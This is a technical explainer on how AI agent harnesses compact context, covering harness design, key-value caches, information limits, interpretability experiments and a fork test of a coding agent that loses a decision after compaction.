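# Context Compaction and the Internal State of AI Agents

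## What context compaction is and where an agent's state is held

Context compaction replaces an AI agent's accumulated history with something shorter so that the agent can keep working on its task. An AI agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command. A model accepts only a limited amount of text per call. When a long task produces more than fits, the software around the model has to shorten the history, usually by having a model summarize it. The model no longer receives anything the summary omits, unless the agent finds it again elsewhere. The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) all compact automatically.

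Users often find that an agent behaves differently after compaction. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, cite reports of agents that drift from their plans, revive approaches they had already rejected, or redo finished work. Whether such an agent is in a different state depends on what counts as its state. The candidates are the text in its context, the model's internal computations, files on a disk, and the trained weights, and compaction rewrites only the text.

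### The agent loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and produces more tokens. The context is the input to a single call to the model, and the context window is the longest input the model accepts. Most current Claude models have a context window of one million tokens. A call does not change the model, so anything the model needs to know about the task, beyond what it learned in training, has to be in the context every time.

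The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software that assembles this context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the context. The harness sends the model each tool's name, description and parameters. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, and the harness executes it and appends the result to the history. Every call begins with a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and operating rules.

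Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. These reasoning blocks (Anthropic calls them thinking blocks) are text like the rest, but vendors often hide or shorten them for the user, and a harness may or may not send old ones back to the model on later calls. The open-source harness Pi, for example, resends the reasoning in a past message only if the current model has the same identifier as the one that wrote it.

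*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure as two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a user's message and adds it to the history. The inner loop shortens the history if it is too long, sends it to the model and appends the response. It then runs any tools the response requests and appends their results. The inner loop repeats until a response requests no tools, and the user then sees that response.

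In their worked example, a user asks Codex to fix a TypeError in main.py. On the first pass, the model asks to read the file. On the second, it finds the fault on line 42 and patches it. On the third, it runs the tests, and the output is so long that the history crosses the harness's threshold, which forces a compaction before the next call. The agent may no longer know what is still failing if the shortened history leaves out the test output, or may forget that it had already chosen a fix if that decision is dropped.

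Sessions of this length are now common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from scratch, or PostTrainBench, where it trains a small language model, averages several hundred thousand tokens. It can also be useful to shorten the history well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. Developers call this context rot, and *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites measured drops in accuracy of 14 to 85 percent.

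Harnesses could keep the full history and write a fresh summary from it for each request. Most already keep the history. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. But summarizing the full history for every request would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a session with 800,000 tokens of history on Claude Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading the history costs $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5, so the user would pay $13 per request and wait about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Harnesses therefore carry the compacted text forward, and each later compaction works on text that includes the previous one's output.

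### Record, files, weights and internal state

The record is the text the harness gives the model: the system prompt, messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Once a compaction replaces the full transcript in the context, the transcript on disk is no longer part of the record. The agent can read it only by opening it like any other file.

Files and running processes are a second store of the agent's state. A web server the agent started before a compaction keeps running afterwards, even if the new record doesn't mention it, and the code the agent wrote is still on disk. Salle and colleagues argue that this makes current benchmarks easier, since an agent can reread its own work and recover much of what the summary left out. The agent can't recover a rule this way if the user stated it only in conversation.

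The weights are the numbers set during training, and compaction does not change them. If an agent has the same tone and habits of judgement before and after compaction, the summary need not have carried them over, because the same weights would tend to produce the same habits in a fresh session.

The internal state is the model's activations and cached vectors at a given moment. Each token becomes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network reads that vector and adds to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the values in it at a particular token and layer are activations. Information moves between tokens through attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a key vector k and a value vector v. For a later token, the layer computes a query vector q, compares it with the earlier keys, and brings in the sum Σ aⱼvⱼ, where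 each weight aⱼ is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and d is the length of the key vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the serving software stores them in the key-value cache instead of computing them again.

The cache is short-lived. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which the user's thinking time took up 92 percent of the session. When a request followed an hour-long gap, the cache had almost always expired. The server then rebuilds the vectors from the text. The same text and weights produce the same vectors, apart from small numerical differences, so rebuilding the cache takes time and money but loses no information. Compaction, by contrast, changes the text from which the server computes the vectors. Key-value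 cache compression methods discard or merge entries in the cache but leave the record unchanged.

Tirmazi and colleagues use "internal state" for the messages, responses, tool results and other data that the agent program tracks, which is mostly the record. When they write that an agent replaces its internal state, they mean that it replaces text. Here the phrase always refers to activations and the key-value cache.

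Three techniques from interpretability research give access to the internal state in this narrower sense.

A probe is a simple readout, usually linear, trained to estimate from an activation vector h whether a concept or condition is present. It computes a score such as w·h + b, where the vector w and the number b are learned from labelled examples. A high score means that the information can be read from h, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

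Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The experimenter adds a chosen direction v at some strength α, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If it does, that is evidence that the direction has a causal role, although a large α can also degrade the output.

Activation patching involves copying activations at a chosen layer and token from one run of the model into another, and checking whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the two runs differ in ways that affect the output. The method works less cleanly for comparing a history with its summary, because their tokens do not line up one to one.

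All of these techniques need access to activations, which developers who use a model through a hosted service seldom have. This partly explains why most research on compaction has studied agents' behavior and very little has examined their internal states.

### Kinds of compaction

The main methods differ in what they leave in the context.

| Kind | Example | What stays in the context | What leaves it |
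|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the working model | Default in the OpenCode harness | System prompt, the summary, an instruction to continue | All earlier messages, reasoning and tool results |
| Summary by another model | The same, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as writer | As above | As above |
| Clearing old tool results | OpenCode's pruning | Messages, tool names and arguments, recent outputs up to 40,000 tokens | Older outputs, each with a placeholder in its place |
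| Clearing old reasoning | A setting in Anthropic's API | Messages, tool calls, tool results, optionally the latest reasoning | Reasoning from earlier turns |
| Truncation | OpenAI's Assistants API, "last_messages" mode | The most recent messages | Everything older |
| Mechanical pruning with a recovery tool | transparent-compact-pi, an extension for Pi | Every user message and all the agent's visible prose, in order, with a short signature for each tool call | Tool outputs and reasoning, which the agent can still look up |

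Woolford and Suzuki's basic distinction between these methods is whether they select what to keep by content or by structure. In summarization, a model predicts what the session will need next and rewrites it in new words, which can change what reads as settled or important. A mechanical method keeps or drops entries by type and position under a fixed rule, without calling a model, so it involves no prediction about the session.

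Tirmazi and colleagues define a similar distinction mathematically. The history is a set of items, each with a size s(x), and the compactor has a budget B. A selection method must keep a subset of the items with total size at most B. A generation method may write any message of length up to B, so it includes selection as a special case. The query arrives only after the compactor has produced its output. This is the same as one-way communication, in which Alice holds the data and sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then answer a question that Alice never saw. They prove that the smallest budget that achieves a given error equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob achieve that error. They also prove that for some families of queries, selection needs a larger budget than generation by a factor that grows as log n.

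The theorem describes the best possible method, and a deployed summariser can fall far short of it. The same paper tested Anthropic's compaction service by putting 15,000 items into its context and stating in advance that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing and much worse than those of a Bloom filter (a compact data structure for membership tests) of the same size. Thousands of separate items are near the worst case for a prose summary because they have no gist to extract. The result is therefore better evidence about how compaction handles exact details than about how it handles plans or decisions.

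Few harnesses use any one method alone. After Claude Code summarises a conversation, it also rereads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, according to Anthropic's *Context window*. For any file over 5,000 tokens, it gives only the path. It also reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in full. Rules that apply only to certain folders entered the conversation when the agent opened a matching file, so Claude Code summarises them with everything else instead of reloading them.

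Using a different model to write the summary mainly saves money. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a setting for this in Docker's agent framework. If the summarising model has a smaller context window than the agent's model, the framework compacts earlier so that the whole conversation still fits. Even when the same model writes the summary, it may see less than the agent did. Pi omits reasoning blocks from the summariser's input, so a decision that the agent stated only in its reasoning can reach the summary only through its visible effects.

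Clearing tool results takes even less computation. OpenCode checks for results to clear after every turn, working backwards through the history, and clears them only if that would free at least 20,000 tokens. By default, Anthropic's API starts clearing at 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Salle and colleagues compared several of these methods in one harness and found that none beat a plain summary written by the working model. Removing reasoning blocks before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not cause a similar drop for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. They ran each task only twice per setting, so they could easily have missed smaller differences.

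Recovery tools differ in how much of the old context they can search. The tool in transparent-compact-pi sends a second agent to search the raw session file, including old reasoning. A rival extension, pi-vcc, lets the agent search earlier entries but not its reasoning. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of one company's harness, describes a simpler method that turns the old context into a file the agent can open and search. In all three cases the material still exists, but the agent has to realise that it is missing something before it will look.

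### When compaction happens

Most harnesses compact when the context reaches some fraction of the window, and Salle and colleagues put the usual figure at 90 to 95 percent. On models with a native window of one million tokens, Claude Code compacts at about 967,000 tokens by default, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 90 percent by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Coder's Mux harness is set to compact at 70 percent and can also compact a workspace that has been idle for a while.

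Services that developers build on tend to set the compaction threshold as an absolute number of tokens. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Chen and colleagues cite a much lower recommendation from Anthropic, to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for certain workloads to avoid context rot.

The compaction threshold determines how often an agent compacts its context. When Salle and colleagues set it at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.7 and 2 times. Scores for the two models with million-token windows barely changed across that range, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench rose from 0.38 to about 0.60 once the threshold reached 260,000.

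The boundary is the point between the last step on the old context and the first step on the new one. Traditionally the agent stops there while the summariser works, but Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a newer option for developers, in which the agent keeps working and the summary replaces the older turns when it is ready. The developer can keep the latest turns word for word and, under certain conditions, the reasoning in them. Claude Code's developer kit emits a message labelled "compact_boundary" after each compaction, so an outside program can at least tell when one has happened.

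### What the model reads before and after

A harness that summarises context shows the model two pieces of its own text: a request for the summary before compaction, and some kind of introduction to the summary after compaction.

Codex sends the entire conversation with a fixed request, producing what Yang and colleagues call a "handoff summary". Their version also keeps the user's earlier instructions, whereas Tirmazi and colleagues describe the summary as replacing the conversation history. Pi requests a summary that "another LLM will use to continue the work", although the reader is normally the same model. The summary has headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. No heading is specifically for how confident the agent was or what it had begun to suspect, though a summariser might still record these under "critical context".

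Developers can change the request. Claude Code accepts a focus for a single compaction or standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. On Amazon's service, a custom prompt completely replaces the default.

The introductions differ more after the boundary. Pi opens the new context with a notice that the earlier history "was compacted into the following summary", but doesn't indicate what is missing. Claude Code's message, as Woolford and Suzuki quote it, is fuller. It states that the latest messages follow the summary unaltered, that the summariser worked "without seeing them" and so the summary may already be stale, and where the complete transcript is stored. Their own extension, transparent-compact-pi, goes further by listing the classes of content it has removed and asking the agent to treat its earlier statements as claims to check. When they removed this guidance, the agent kept to its earlier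 direction somewhat less often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An outsider cannot make this comparison for OpenAI's compaction service because the service returns an encrypted item. The item carries forward what OpenAI calls "key prior state and reasoning", and the developer passes it back on the next call but cannot read it.

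## What happens to activations when the context is replaced

A model computes new activations from the compacted text, so anything it had worked out from the old text is lost unless the new context states it or contains enough for the model to work it out again.

### One compaction, step by step

Take the earlier example of a coding agent whose test output pushes the history over the harness's threshold. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, give a compact notation for what happens next. With the letters slightly changed, the context before step t is

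c = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where I is the system prompt and task, each a is a response from the model, and each o is the observation that followed it. The server holds keys and values for every token the model has processed so far. Those tokens may not include the test output, because the harness checks the length before each call. In that case the model first reads the output during the summary call, as material to summarise.

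For that call, the harness adds an instruction q to the end of the context, and the model generates a summary m:

m ~ π(· | c ⊕ q).

Here π is the model's probability distribution over responses to a given context, and ⊕ joins two texts. The summary is a sample from this distribution, so summarizing the same history again could keep different information. The model writes the summary token by token, and the activations behind each token can draw on the whole history, which the agent can no longer access once the summary is finished.

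The harness then builds the new context:

c̃ = (I, m, the last k steps).

Jiang and colleagues set k = 1 in their experiments. Yang and colleagues reproduce the text that Codex places before the summary. It begins "Another language model started to solve this problem", so in the new context, the agent's earlier decisions appear to be a different model's.

A server reuses cached vectors only as far as a new prompt matches an old one token for token from the start. After compaction, the match ends where the summary begins. *Callo* (2026), a paper on serving software, uses the term "invalidated" for cached vectors that an edit has made unusable in this way. The old vectors stay in memory until the server needs the space, but later requests in the session don't match them either.

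Finally, the server runs the new prompt through the model, which computes new vectors even for the summary. When the model wrote the summary, it could attend to the full history as it computed each token's key and value. Now it can attend to only the system prompt, the task and the earlier part of the summary. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as (kᵢ′, vᵢ′) ≠ (kᵢ, vᵢ) for a retained token i. The paper's method keeps the old vectors, so the vectors themselves carry information forward. In ordinary compaction, only the text is carried forward, and the agent's next action starts from the activations at the last token of the new prompt.

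### Summaries from inside and outside the running context

Codex puts its summary instruction in a final user message, after the history. If the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the model has the same activations on the history during the summary call as it had while working. A conclusion the model computed but never wrote down can therefore affect the wording of the summary. It may not, however, because the instruction is to summarize progress, decisions, constraints and next steps, and to be concise.

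A separate summariser's context opens with different text from the agent's, and the history is often reformatted as a transcript. Because the first tokens differ, all the activations on the history differ, even if the weights are the same. If the summariser is a different model, its vectors are not in the same space as the agent's. The summariser has to reconstruct the agent's situation as an outside reader would.

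This matters most when the harness leaves reasoning out of the transcript, as Pi does. For example, an agent might rerun a failing test three times and conclude, only in its reasoning, that the network is at fault and the code is fine. The transcript would then contain three identical commands and three failures. A summariser working from it could reasonably list the test as an open bug, and the agent would resume work by looking for a fault it had already ruled out.

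A summary written from inside the running context can draw on more material, but it is not necessarily better. In the comparison by Salle and colleagues described earlier, removing reasoning before the summary hurt one of three models on PaperBench, so the extra material is sometimes redundant.

### Which activations stay the same

In a standard transformer, a token attends to itself and to earlier tokens, never to later ones. Write xᵢ for the token at position i and hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for its activation after layer l. Before the first layer, hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ depends only on xᵢ and its position. Each layer then computes

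hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = F⁽ˡ⁾(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

By induction over the layers, every activation at position i depends only on x₁, …, xᵢ. So if a compaction leaves the first p tokens unchanged, their activations are unchanged too. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed a single field in a prompt and found that the keys and values before it deviated by exactly 0.0.

In most harnesses, this protected prefix is the system prompt and the tool definitions, so a rule in the system prompt has the same keys and values before and after compaction. Later tokens can still attend to it more or less than before, because their queries come from the new text.

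When the harness keeps messages word for word after the summary, their activations can still change because the text before them has changed. *PatchKV* (2026) distinguishes the common prefix of two prompts, where tokens keep both their position and their "causal history", from a matching suffix, where they may not keep either. Suppose the user's last message is "do it the second way". Before compaction, the activations on "second" could draw on an earlier message that listed two ways. Afterwards, they can draw only on whatever information about that list is in the summary. If there is none, "the second way" no longer refers to anything in the context.

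This can also happen within a single message. *HiState* (2026) describes how Codex shortens a user message that is too long for the remaining space by replacing its middle with an omission marker. If everything before the message is unchanged, the beginning keeps its cached vectors, but the model has to compute new ones for the end, even though the words there are the same.

Server operators notice this mainly as extra computation. *ReFold* (2026) traced one agent run in which the harness masked tool outputs as they aged. Each masking changed text near the middle of the prompt and invalidated the cache for everything after it, so the cache-hit rate fell to 23 percent, compared with 84 percent when the harness left the history unchanged. Some systems reuse the old vectors anyway, in new positions or after new text, but as *KV-LTM* (2026) notes, only an unmodified prefix guarantees the same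 result as a fresh computation.

How much the new activations differ from the old ones depends on the text. *AgentKVShift* (2026) defines the difference at each layer as a residual, R = K_fresh − K_reuse for the keys and likewise for the values. It notes that reusing old vectors distorts attention even when the retrieved text is relevant. Li's results suggest that the effect is often small. He computed the vectors for a block of text in isolation, moved them into a new context, and compared the model's next-token scores with those from a full recomputation. Across twelve models, the cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.999, where 1 means the two sets of scores point in the same direction.

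Those blocks were mostly policies and tool descriptions, which make sense by themselves. Li also tested a decision that depended on two linked facts, one of which defined what the other was for. The model agreed with the full recomputation 76 percent of the time when both facts were in one block, but only 46 percent when they were in separately computed blocks. Splitting two unrelated facts lowered agreement by only 4 points. By analogy, a self-contained message that survives compaction probably has much the same effect as before, while one that depends on deleted text may not. The analogy is imperfect because Li kept the earlier text in the context, whereas compaction removes it.

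### Conclusions stored in the cache

Li's main experiment bears on what a harness loses when it discards the cache. The prompt contained a policy, such as a rule to cancel an order only if its status is pending, and a field giving the status. Li processed the prompt with one status, then replaced only the field's cached keys and values with those for the other status. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, it kept giving the old answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement scored −0.028 on a scale where 0 is no change in the decision and 1 is the full switch. Recomputing everything after the field produced the full switch.

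This happened because the model had already combined the rule with the status while processing the prompt. It stored the result in the vectors of later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, and used those vectors to make the final decision. Copying the vectors of the eight most influential later tokens recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while copying those of eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. When Li inserted vectors that encoded the opposite conclusion, the model's decision matched them instead of the status in the prompt.

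A full cache therefore contains intermediate conclusions that appear nowhere in the text, and compaction discards them. If the summary includes both the policy and the status, the model will combine them again when it reads the summary. If it includes only one, the model can't recover the conclusion unless the summary states it.

The stored conclusions may matter less for agents that reason at length. When Li let Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning before answering, replacing the field's vectors alone always produced the new answer, because the model read the field again. The experiments used short prompts with one decision each. A model could build up many such conclusions about a codebase over a long session, but Li did not measure that.

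### How much information can cross

The size of a cache is a poor guide to how much a compaction loses. Take a hypothetical model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, a head being one of several attention computations that run in parallel. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB,

where the first 2 is for the key and the value. A history of 176,128 tokens takes 21.5 GiB. A 3,000-token summary takes 375 MiB, about 59 times less.

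The amount of memory freed by dropping old text varies a good deal between models. *MEMENTO* (2026) compares Qwen3, which has 8 key-value heads, with Olmo-3-7B, which has 32. In Olmo, 24 of the 32 layers store vectors only for the latest 4,096 tokens, so dropping old text frees much less memory than the simple formula gives.

However, the server can rebuild all 21.5 GiB from the text. If the vocabulary has 2¹⁷ tokens, each token takes 17 bits to identify, so the whole history fits in about 366 KiB and the summary in about 6 KiB. If only the summary carries over, the 375 MiB of new vectors can contain at most about 6 KiB of information about the old session.

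This is a case of a general inequality. Let H_old be the internal state just before the boundary and H_new the state just after it. Let C be all the carriers taken together. Then

I(H_old; H_new) ≤ I(H_old; C),

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The weights are fixed, so the model computes H_new from C, perhaps with some numerical noise that has nothing to do with the session. Anyone who knows C therefore learns nothing more about H_old by also seeing H_new. The new state alone can't contain more about H_old than C and H_new do together, and together they contain only what C does. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

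This holds only if C is complete. C includes the system prompt, the summary, any kept messages, any stored vectors and any files the agent reads after the boundary. It also includes the user's next message if that message responds to something from before the boundary. Someone who leaves out the files, for example, could mistake information passed through a file for something that survived in the model.

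Two very similar states can have no mutual information, because mutual information depends on what varies from session to session. Habits that come from the weights, such as politeness, contribute nothing to I(H_old; H_new) if they are the same in every session. An emotion vector could also give the same reading for both states because the new text happens to evoke the same emotion concept. H_old was computed from the old record, so an experimenter who has saved that record can recreate the old state as often as needed, which makes fork experiments on a coding agent possible.

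The inequality doesn't give the number of bits a particular task needs. To find that, Tirmazi and colleagues look at the questions an agent must be able to answer after compaction. They prove that compaction is equivalent to one-way communication. A compaction method consists of one function that turns the history into a message and another that turns the message and a later question into an answer. Alice and Bob's protocol consists of the same two functions, so any budget that works for one works for the other, with the same error.

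Lower limits on the budget are useful because they hold for every possible model, however capable. Suppose an agent has scanned a repository and recorded its N dependencies, each identified by a string of m bits. After compaction, the user supplies a list of packages with known vulnerabilities and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list could name any package, so the compacted context has to determine the exact set of dependencies. When the dependencies are few compared with all possible packages, that takes on the order of N × m bits, about as much as storing the full list of dependencies.

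The proof of the gap between selecting and generating, mentioned earlier, uses a similar construction. The history can contain any subset of n possible items, each of which takes log₂ n bits to keep. A generated message can use one bit per possible item to mark which are present, for a total of n bits. A method that can only keep items has to keep all n when all are present, which takes n log₂ n bits.

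The limit also helps explain the near-random answers in their test of Anthropic's service. Claude Opus 4.8 compacted 15,000 web addresses from about 7,280 kilobits to about 14 kilobits. Its error rates in three runs were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, compared with 0.02 when it had the full list in context, so the loss came from the compaction. By their formula, the lowest possible error rate with B bits for N items is ½ · 2^(−B/N), which is about 0.26 for summaries of this size. Even an ideal compactor would have missed about a quarter of the questions, and the rest of the error came from the way the model wrote the summary.

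The theory covers only what is in the compacted context. An agent that can reopen the dependency file doesn't need those N × m bits in its summary. The theorem also covers only one compaction, which the paper describes as the most favourable case. If nothing else carries information forward, the limits get tighter as a session goes on, because each summary is the agent's only record of the span it replaced, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly depended on history length in four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

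### What happens when an agent loses its reasoning

None of this settles which parts of an old state an agent needs. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this question for reasoning that an agent has already acted on. Their agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, worked on WorkBuddyBench, a set of 260 long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, their method split the new reasoning into paragraphs, used a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, to measure how predictable each paragraph was, and replaced the most predictable 80 percent with a placeholder. It left actions and tool results unchanged.

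The average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. All of the gain came from the security tasks, where the score rose from 0.478 to 0.707, while scores in the other three categories fell somewhat. On a subset of 80 tasks, even deleting all the reasoning gave a higher average (0.718) than keeping it (0.627). Much of the old reasoning is evidently unnecessary, at least for this agent. The paper's other experiments are designed to identify which reasoning is necessary.

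In the first of these, Wang and colleagues took 265 points from 31 tasks where the method could compact the history, and gave the context at each point to Qwen3.5 9B. A linear probe then used the model's activations to estimate whether the agent would later rederive something, reason further or replan. The agent did so after 112 of the points. On tasks left out of its training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.844, which is the chance that it scores a random point where the agent did one of these things higher than a random point where it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

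DeepSeek wrote the reasoning and took the actions, while Qwen only read the text, and nobody measured DeepSeek's activations. The result therefore shows that the text at the boundary contains cues to later rework, and that Qwen represents those cues in a form a linear probe can use. DeepSeek's activations may well contain them too, since it had the same text. Comparing the probe with simple features of the text, such as how long ago the agent last saved a file, would help show how much the activations add.

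The second experiment patched activations, again in Qwen. For each of 47 samples from 8 tasks, Wang and colleagues computed the next-token distribution with the full history (P_full) and with the old reasoning deleted (P_del). They then reran the deleted version, but replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one layer l, with the activation from the full-history run. This gave a third distribution, P_patch. Their measure is

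Repair(l) = 1 − D(P_full ‖ P_patch) / D(P_full ‖ P_del),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. A Repair of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and 1 means that it completely restored the full-history distribution.

| Layer patched | Mean Repair | 95% interval | Same most likely token as full history |
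|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.027–0.076 | 68% |
| 16 | 0.195 | 0.170–0.235 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.459 | 0.392–0.537 | 85% |
| 24 | 0.622 | 0.545–0.700 | 85% |
| 28 | 0.724 | 0.667–0.788 | 87% |
| 31 | 0.978 | 0.964–0.986 | 94% |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000–1.000 | 100% |

The high values at the end of the table are much less impressive than they look, because the model's architecture largely guarantees them. Qwen has 32 layers and computes the next-token distribution only from the last token's activation after layer 32, so copying that activation must restore the output, whatever the activation contains. Wang and colleagues prove this and include the layer as a check on their code. Only one layer remains after layer 31, so the value of 0.978 there is also close to guaranteed.

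The middle layers are more informative. At layer 4, the last token's activation contains almost no information from the old reasoning. By layer 20, it contains enough for the patch to undo nearly half of the divergence, and the rest arrives through attention in later layers. The last column shows that the most likely token matched in 68 percent of samples even at layer 4, where the patch repaired almost nothing. Deleting the reasoning therefore probably left the most likely token unchanged in most samples.

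Wang and colleagues then checked where the agent's conclusions were at each of the 265 points. At 52 points, some task-specific plan, constraint or conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning. At the other 213, everything of this kind was already in code, files, tool results or feedback the agent had received. The agent went on to do rework of the kinds the probe predicted in 67.3 percent of the first group and 36.2 percent of the second.

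Part of this difference could come from the tasks, since a hard task might produce both more unwritten conclusions and more replanning. Comparing points within the same task reduced the gap to 19.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 37.1, so the direction is fairly secure but the size is uncertain. Even within a task, an agent halfway through a plan has both more unwritten conclusions and more thinking left to do, so the comparison doesn't establish that the missing text caused the rework.

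The controlled deletions are better evidence on that point. Here the agent continued from a fixed state, and only the available reasoning changed.

| Starting state | Reasoning kept | Score | Amount of new reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office task, partway through | All | 0.872 | 1,817 |
| Office task, partway through | None | 0.815 | 7,491 |
| Test of position | All | 0.872 | – |
| Test of position | Latest only | 0.872 | – |
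| Test of position | All except latest | 0.760 | – |
| Test of position | None | 0.675 | – |
| Relevant code already on disk | All | 0.759 | 1,289 |
| Relevant code already on disk | None | 0.759 | 3,222 |

The agent scored as well with only its latest reasoning as with all of it, and clearly worse when only the latest was deleted. Once it had saved the relevant code, deleting its reasoning no longer affected the score, but it then produced two and a half times as much new reasoning. It reached the same result by redoing some of the thinking, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that its state stayed the same. The scores are also rough. Deleting all reasoning gave 0.815 in one test and 0.675 in another, although both tests had the same score when all reasoning was kept.

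The clearest case involved an error message. When the message stayed in the context, the agent went straight to editing the file in all nine runs. When Wang and colleagues hid it, the agent instead ran another command in all nine and got the same error again. The agent thus recovered the information from the environment, which took one extra step.

All these experiments deleted text without replacing it with a summary. The nearest deployed equivalent is a setting in Anthropic's *Context editing* that clears old reasoning before the prompt reaches the model. A summariser that can read the reasoning could record the unstated conclusions, which would put the agent in the same position as one that had already saved them to a file. If Wang and colleagues are right about why deletion hurts, such a summary should prevent most of the harm, while one that covers only visible actions should prevent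 little.

Testing this would require a comparison on the acting model with real summaries. Behaviour could be measured as Jiang and colleagues do. They let the agent continue from the compacted context c̃ and compute, for each token of its later actions, the divergence D(π(· | c̃, s) ‖ π(· | c, s)), where s is everything the agent has done and seen since the boundary. They use the total to train better summaries. The same procedure could also record the activations under c and c̃ at each token of s. Because s is identical in both runs, this avoids the usual problem of aligning a history with its summary.

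## How a decision survives a compaction or is lost

When an agent has chosen an approach but not started building it, the choice may exist only in its reasoning, which a compaction can remove. Woolford and Suzuki found a coding session in which this happened. They restarted the session more than 250 times from just before the compaction to see when the agent kept or dropped its choice.

### A copy function the agent had decided to intercept

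The session came from a tool that Woolford and Suzuki use to generate coding sessions in bulk, and nobody had set it up to make compaction fail. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card, developed a project in the Pi harness, while Claude Sonnet played the user.

The user complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse had stray line breaks, trailing spaces and extra indentation when pasted. They wanted the agent to find the cause, get one case working as a normal Pi extension (an add-on that runs inside the harness), and report anything an extension could not do.

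When a user releases the mouse button, Pi runs a short chain of functions that copies the selected text to the clipboard. The agent worked out that an extension can reach the object these functions belong to, because Pi passes it to any extension that adds a widget to the screen. So an extension could add an invisible widget, take the object, and hook one of its copy functions, meaning replace it with a version that cleans up the text. The agent settled on this plan in its reasoning, where it called the object the TUI (terminal user interface).

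Pi compacted the session at entry 334, before the agent had written any of the extension. The new context contained none of the reasoning about the decision. By entry 381 the agent had concluded that Pi offered no hooks for the clipboard. It built a workaround and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook". The simulated user objected, and in the next turn the agent again found the hook, which had been in Pi's source code throughout.

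### Restarting the session from the same point

A fork test restarts one saved session many times from just before the compaction boundary and varies only whether and how the harness compacts it. It needs many runs because a model samples its output, so a single run might keep or lose the plan by chance. Woolford and Suzuki saved the session up to entry 333, along with the project files, the agent's home directory, its temporary files and the terminal log. The history was already over Pi's threshold, so each restarted run began with a compaction. Because this was the session's first compaction, the history contained no earlier summary that could favour one method.

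They compared three compactors, with 35 runs each:

- Pi's default has the working model write a summary under fixed headings, without seeing the old reasoning.
- The extension pi-vcc builds a digest without calling a model. It keeps the user's first request in shortened form, the files read and changed, a few commands, and the most recent stretch of the session.
- Their own extension, transparent-compact-pi, prunes the record mechanically but keeps the agent's visible prose word for word. It also tells the agent what is missing and lets it search the old session, including its reasoning.

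None of the three puts old reasoning into the new context, so no agent started with the decision stated there.

A run ended when the agent handed control back to the user, or after 90 minutes. It counted as "kept" if the agent had committed code that hooked Pi's own mouse copy, so that an ordinary selection came out clean. The code could reach the interface object in any way. A separate command for clean copying did not count, even if it worked well, and neither did a hook that the agent had planned but not committed. The criterion therefore measures continuity much more than quality.

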